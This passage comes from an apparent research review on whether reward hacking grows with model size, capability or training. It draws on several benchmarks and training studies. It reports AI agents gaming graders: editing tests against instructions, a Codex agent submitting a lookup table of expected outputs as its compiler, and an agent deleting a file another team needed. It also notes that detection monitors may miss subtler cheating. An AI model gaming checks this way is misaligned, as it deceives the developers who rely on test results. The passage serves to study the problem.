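Instruction tuning may account for part of the rise from 7 to 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter scores match those that Beigi and colleagues give elsewhere for a model without instruction tuning, while the 14-billion-parameter scores match their main run, which used a tuned model. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model had a grader-prediction score of 0.74, close to the 14-billion-parameter model's 0.78, and a hack rate above 0.48. The large gap between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is harder to explain this way.

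### Learning to predict the grader

The grader-prediction score comes from asking the model about a fixed collection of programs that passed the proxy tests but failed the complete ones. For each program, the model had to say whether it was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models rated the replies. The score is the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

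In the 14-billion-parameter model, these abilities developed one after another. The model began to assess correctness around step 27, to predict the tests' verdict at step 47 and to explain the loophole at step 103. Its hack rate didn't stay above 25% until step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints with hack rates below 5%, those with low scores averaged a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores averaged 37%.

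Beigi and colleagues then looked for directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy measured without the flawed tests barely changed, from 61% to 59%. This is evidence that the abilities contribute to exploitation, although the intervention also reduced partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures.

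If larger policies learn to predict their graders more readily, that could explain why they exploit them more, and it would make their behavior closer to the deliberate manipulation called adversarial Goodhart. But the order of events doesn't show that the model understood the grader before its first exploit. In the paper's example, the model submits an exploit at step 40 while apparently believing it to be correct. Occasional lucky exploits may have taught the model what the tests miss, and that knowledge may have made exploits more frequent. In that case, the smallest model's low score could be a result of rarely exploiting the tests rather than the cause.

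An experiment by Beigi and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They switched a model that was already exploiting the tests to the gold reward, and its hack rate fell from 40% to 3% while its grader-prediction score hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, the hack rate passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model's retained knowledge of the grader could explain the faster return. But the model was also still exploiting the tests in 3% of its answers, so training may only have had to make a known exploit more frequent.

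Being able to explain an exploit also differs from tending to use it. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had the highest grader-prediction score, 0.82, but its hack rate was only 0.48, lower than that of the other tuned models of about its size.

### Size, coding skill or training length

The size a policy needs to discover an exploit must depend on the exploit, because much smaller policies exploit other graders. Deng and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter policy exploited programming tests, and Wang's 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled judges on mathematics. Fully trained models can show equally sharp limits. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, two of five models always cheated when the solution to a puzzle was in an obvious file, but never when the file was even slightly harder to find.

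Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, also found no simple relationship between a model's size and whether it discovered the exploit. They trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles where the models could edit both the puzzle and the program that checked the answer. Only two learned to cheat without having seen examples of cheating: a 3-billion-parameter general-purpose Qwen2.5 model and a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The smaller one changed the puzzle to match an answer it could reach.

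The other six then trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated in more than 80% of answers at their peak. Llama and Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters stayed below 20%, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama also hardly cheated. The comparison also mixes size with training method, because Khalifa and colleagues updated all the parameters of the smaller models but only small added modules in the larger ones.

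The smaller models could still cheat. When cheating made up at least 5% of a smaller set of worked solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Llama then cheated about 80% of the time, so its obstacle was a low propensity to use the exploit rather than an inability to carry it out. At the 5% level it had seen only about 100 examples of cheating, compared with roughly 190 in the first experiment, so the share of examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

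Coding skill could still explain the results of Beigi and colleagues. Untuned Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters all had hack rates between 0.45 and 0.50, which suggests that a policy doesn't need specialized coding training to find these loopholes. But the three models were about the same size and could all write code, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of size from that of general programming ability.

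Training length could also produce an apparent threshold, because models of every size had the same training budget. The 14-billion-parameter model passed a hack rate of 25% only at step 164. If onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, a model with a quarter of the exposure would need about 650 steps to reach that rate. Beigi and colleagues describe the smallest model as having converged, but the rate of a rare exploit can stay near zero for a long time before it rises quickly.

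The smallest model's final hack rate of 8% is hard to explain if it had not yet found the exploit. But an exploit that common should have spread quickly if it reliably passed the tests. Either training stopped just as the exploit was starting to spread, or many of the 8% were ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, which count as hacks because the definition depends only on the two scores. Longer training would distinguish these explanations. Showing the 1.5-billion-parameter model a few examples of the exploit first, as Khalifa and colleagues did with theirs, would test whether it lacked the skill to use the loopholes or had just not found them.

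## Comparisons between finished models

Researchers also compare released models by giving them tasks with a loophole and counting how often each model uses it. These comparisons include far more capable models than the training experiments do, but they mostly measure a model's propensity to cheat after whatever training its developer gave it. Nobody trains the models against the benchmark's grader, so researchers can't measure when exploitation begins during training or compare models at equal KL distance.

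Differences in training are the main difficulty in comparing finished models. A stronger model has often had more reinforcement learning, with different graders, and its developer may have worked harder to discourage cheating. Many developers don't publish parameter counts. The models may also run in different harnesses, the software that lets a model edit files and run commands. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven frontier agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Each model ran in its own harness, and the paper assumes that the harness doesn't affect a model's tendency to cheat. However, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that models generally cheated more in a harness with more tools.

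### Visible and hidden tests

The best evidence that stronger models exploit less comes from *SpecBench*, which has 30 programming tasks ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The researchers then run hidden tests that combine those features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a correct program passes both sets. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

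Agents revise their programs over many steps, and two of the three search methods use the visible score to choose which version to keep or develop. This optimizes the programs against a fixed proxy, although the model's parameters never change.

Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. Even the strongest models had a gap. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

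### When the program just doesn't work

A model can have a large gap without exploiting anything if it can build each feature but can't reliably make the features work together. Suppose a model always gets single features right, and each pair of features works together with an independent probability of 0.9. A hidden test of three features involves three pairs, so the program passes with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. For a weaker model with a pair probability of 0.7, the figure is 34%. The gaps between the single-feature and hidden-test pass rates are therefore 27 and 66 points.

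Much of the measured gap seems to be of this kind. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written separate, unconnected code for each feature, and weaker models did this more. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Adding tests of combined features to the visible set narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database, but barely changed it on several other tasks and widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. If agents had merely neglected whatever the visible tests didn't check, the gap should have narrowed on most tasks.

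A program can score higher on visible tests than on hidden ones even when nobody has optimized it against the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which the suite used in its development never checked for.

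The measure can also err in the other direction, because a program that does nothing fails both sets of tests and so has no gap. As models improve, the gap may therefore rise from zero and then fall. The models in *SpecBench* passed nearly all the visible tests, so the comparison covers only the range where the gap falls.

One of the most blatant exploits came from a strong model. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted the table as its own compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table had a higher visible score. Stronger models could produce more exploits like this even if their average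 gap between visible and hidden scores shrinks.

*SpecBench* therefore gives good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of weaker models' work more than that of stronger models' work. Whether the cause is a shortcut or a lack of skill makes little difference to a developer who relies on those tests. But the results don't show that weaker models are more inclined to look for shortcuts.

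The ranking of models also depends on the task. The *SpecBench* paper includes, as an appendix, an earlier study of how often three models improved a visible score without improving the real one. When the models sped up code for graphics processors, the rate was 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex. On ten optimization problems such as scheduling and packing, the order reversed, with rates of 33.3% for Claude, 43.3% for Gemini and 55.7% for GPT, though these varied widely between trials.

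### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong and colleagues distinguished cheating from bad work by giving models coding tasks that could not be passed honestly. They took problems from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a function that should return 2 according to the specification had to return 3 to pass. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so a model that passed must have broken its instructions.

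Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more. GPT-5, the highest-performing of the eight models, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value. With contradictory tests, it cheated on 54%, close to the rates for Claude Opus 4.1 (50%) and OpenAI's o3 (49%). GPT-4.1 cheated in only 13 of about 700 attempts at those tasks. Among Anthropic's models, however, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7.

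These rates, and the gaps between models, also depend heavily on the instructions. On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only asked them to implement the function and leave the tests unchanged. When the prompt also told them to stop and report flawed tests, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench, giving the models a phrase for handing a flawed task to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. The benchmark partly measures how a model responds to instructions about flawed tests, which depends on its training as well as its capability.

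### How both results can be true

A model that can't build a working system looks like an exploiter in *SpecBench*, but a model too weak to cheat successfully in *ImpossibleBench* gets the same score as one that refuses to cheat. This is because an *ImpossibleBench* run counts as cheating only if it passes the tests, which will often require fixing the original bug as well as getting around the altered test.

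The invented models below are equally willing to cheat, but the benchmarks rank them in opposite orders.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two features work together | 70% | 90% |
| *SpecBench* gap on tests of three features | 66 points | 27 points |
| Chance of trying to cheat on an impossible task | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of succeeding when it tries | 30% | 80% |
| *ImpossibleBench* cheating rate | 18% | 48% |

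If the stronger model tried to cheat only 40% of the time, its cheating rate would still be 32%, well above the weaker model's 18%.

The honest-success argument also applies to *SpecBench* but not to *ImpossibleBench*, where no model can pass honestly. A stronger model could therefore exploit less than a weaker one on ordinary tasks because it is good at them, and still cheat more when the task is impossible.

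This may also explain why two benchmarks seem to disagree about the effect of task difficulty. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs, which could be solved honestly or through a shortcut. The harder versions kept the same shortcuts but required more honest work. A typical successful solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with models cheating more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. In Thaman's tasks, difficulty made honest work less attractive while the shortcut stayed as easy as before. Honest work never succeeds in *ImpossibleBench*, so extra difficulty mainly makes it harder to cheat.

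### The spread among current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers much newer models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
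|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and their cheating rates are among the lowest in the table. This is strong evidence against the idea that greater capability always brings more cheating, whatever the training, but much weaker evidence that capability reduces cheating. The strongest models also tend to be the newest, and their developers have had more time to find and discourage this behavior. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% in Opus 5 to 4.1% in Opus 5.5, but greater capability, different training, or both could explain the drop.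 They could also explain the difference of almost 55 percentage points between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to Neon means little. The measure also includes behavior other than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was using. A less capable model might do that through carelessness, so inability may inflate some of these scores, as it does in *SpecBench*.

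Counting all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, removes one part of this problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), did this on cybersecurity tasks. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI concludes that training techniques, including alignment training, have a substantial effect on cheating. It used a language model to detect the attempts and treats the measured rates as lower bounds. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to notice. The monitor would then miss more of their attempts, which could hide a rising trend.

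### Same size, different training

Comparing two models of the same size can show how much difference training makes. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same 671-billion-parameter architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model.

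| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate (95% interval) | 0.6% (0.1–2.6%) | 13.9% (10.0–18.5%) |
| Exploit rate on harder versions | 3.9% | 22.3% |
| Tasks solved correctly | 77.8% | 81.2% |

R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's, and it was higher in all four families of tasks. The intervals may be too narrow, because they were calculated as if each step of a task were a separate observation, but the gap in exploit rates is too large for this to matter much. Parameter count can't explain the gap, and a difference of 3.4 points in correct solutions seems too small to explain it.

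Comparing V3 with R1-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference, because, as Thaman points out, their entire post-training differed. V3 also learned from supervised examples that R1-Zero didn't receive, which may have taught it to do tasks the way users expect. Without those examples, R1-Zero might have used more shortcuts even if reinforcement learning had no effect.

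Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at other developers. Among OpenAI's models, for example, the rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and between 6.8% and 11.8% for four models trained to reason at length. But the comparison depends partly on how Thaman classified the models. Thaman treats Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0%) as the conventionally trained model in the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%), although Sonnet 4.5's training also included reinforcement learning.

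Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the exploit rate is about 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus never exploited the standard tasks, while o3 exploited them 11.8% of the time. Differences in training could easily hide a moderate effect of capability in a sample like this.

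### Stages of one training run

Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself removes more of these differences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether a model tries to do the intended task or to get a high score from its grader. Researchers normally can't tell the two apart, because the grader usually rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers could discover this only by moving the coin.

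To test whether o3 would do what its grader rewarded or what users and developers wanted, researchers fine-tuned each saved version of the model on invented documents. These taught it that the grader rewarded one behavior while users or developers wanted another. A hypothetical set of documents might say that the grader rewards short answers but users prefer long ones. The researchers then measured how often the model behaved in each way. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

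All the versions came from one run at one developer and had the same architecture, parameter count and pretraining, so none of these factors can explain the trend. But later versions were more capable and had also spent longer learning from graders, and the comparison can't separate these two changes. It also can't show the effect of size, because size was constant. A model that prefers what it believes its grader wants may be more likely to exploit a reward model, but the experiment measured only that preference, not the gap between proxy and gold reward.

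To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train a small and a large model the same way, as Beigi and colleagues did with coding loopholes, and apply this test to both. They could then compare versions of the two models that solve the same share of tasks, to see whether the larger one sides with its grader more often for reasons other than greater skill.
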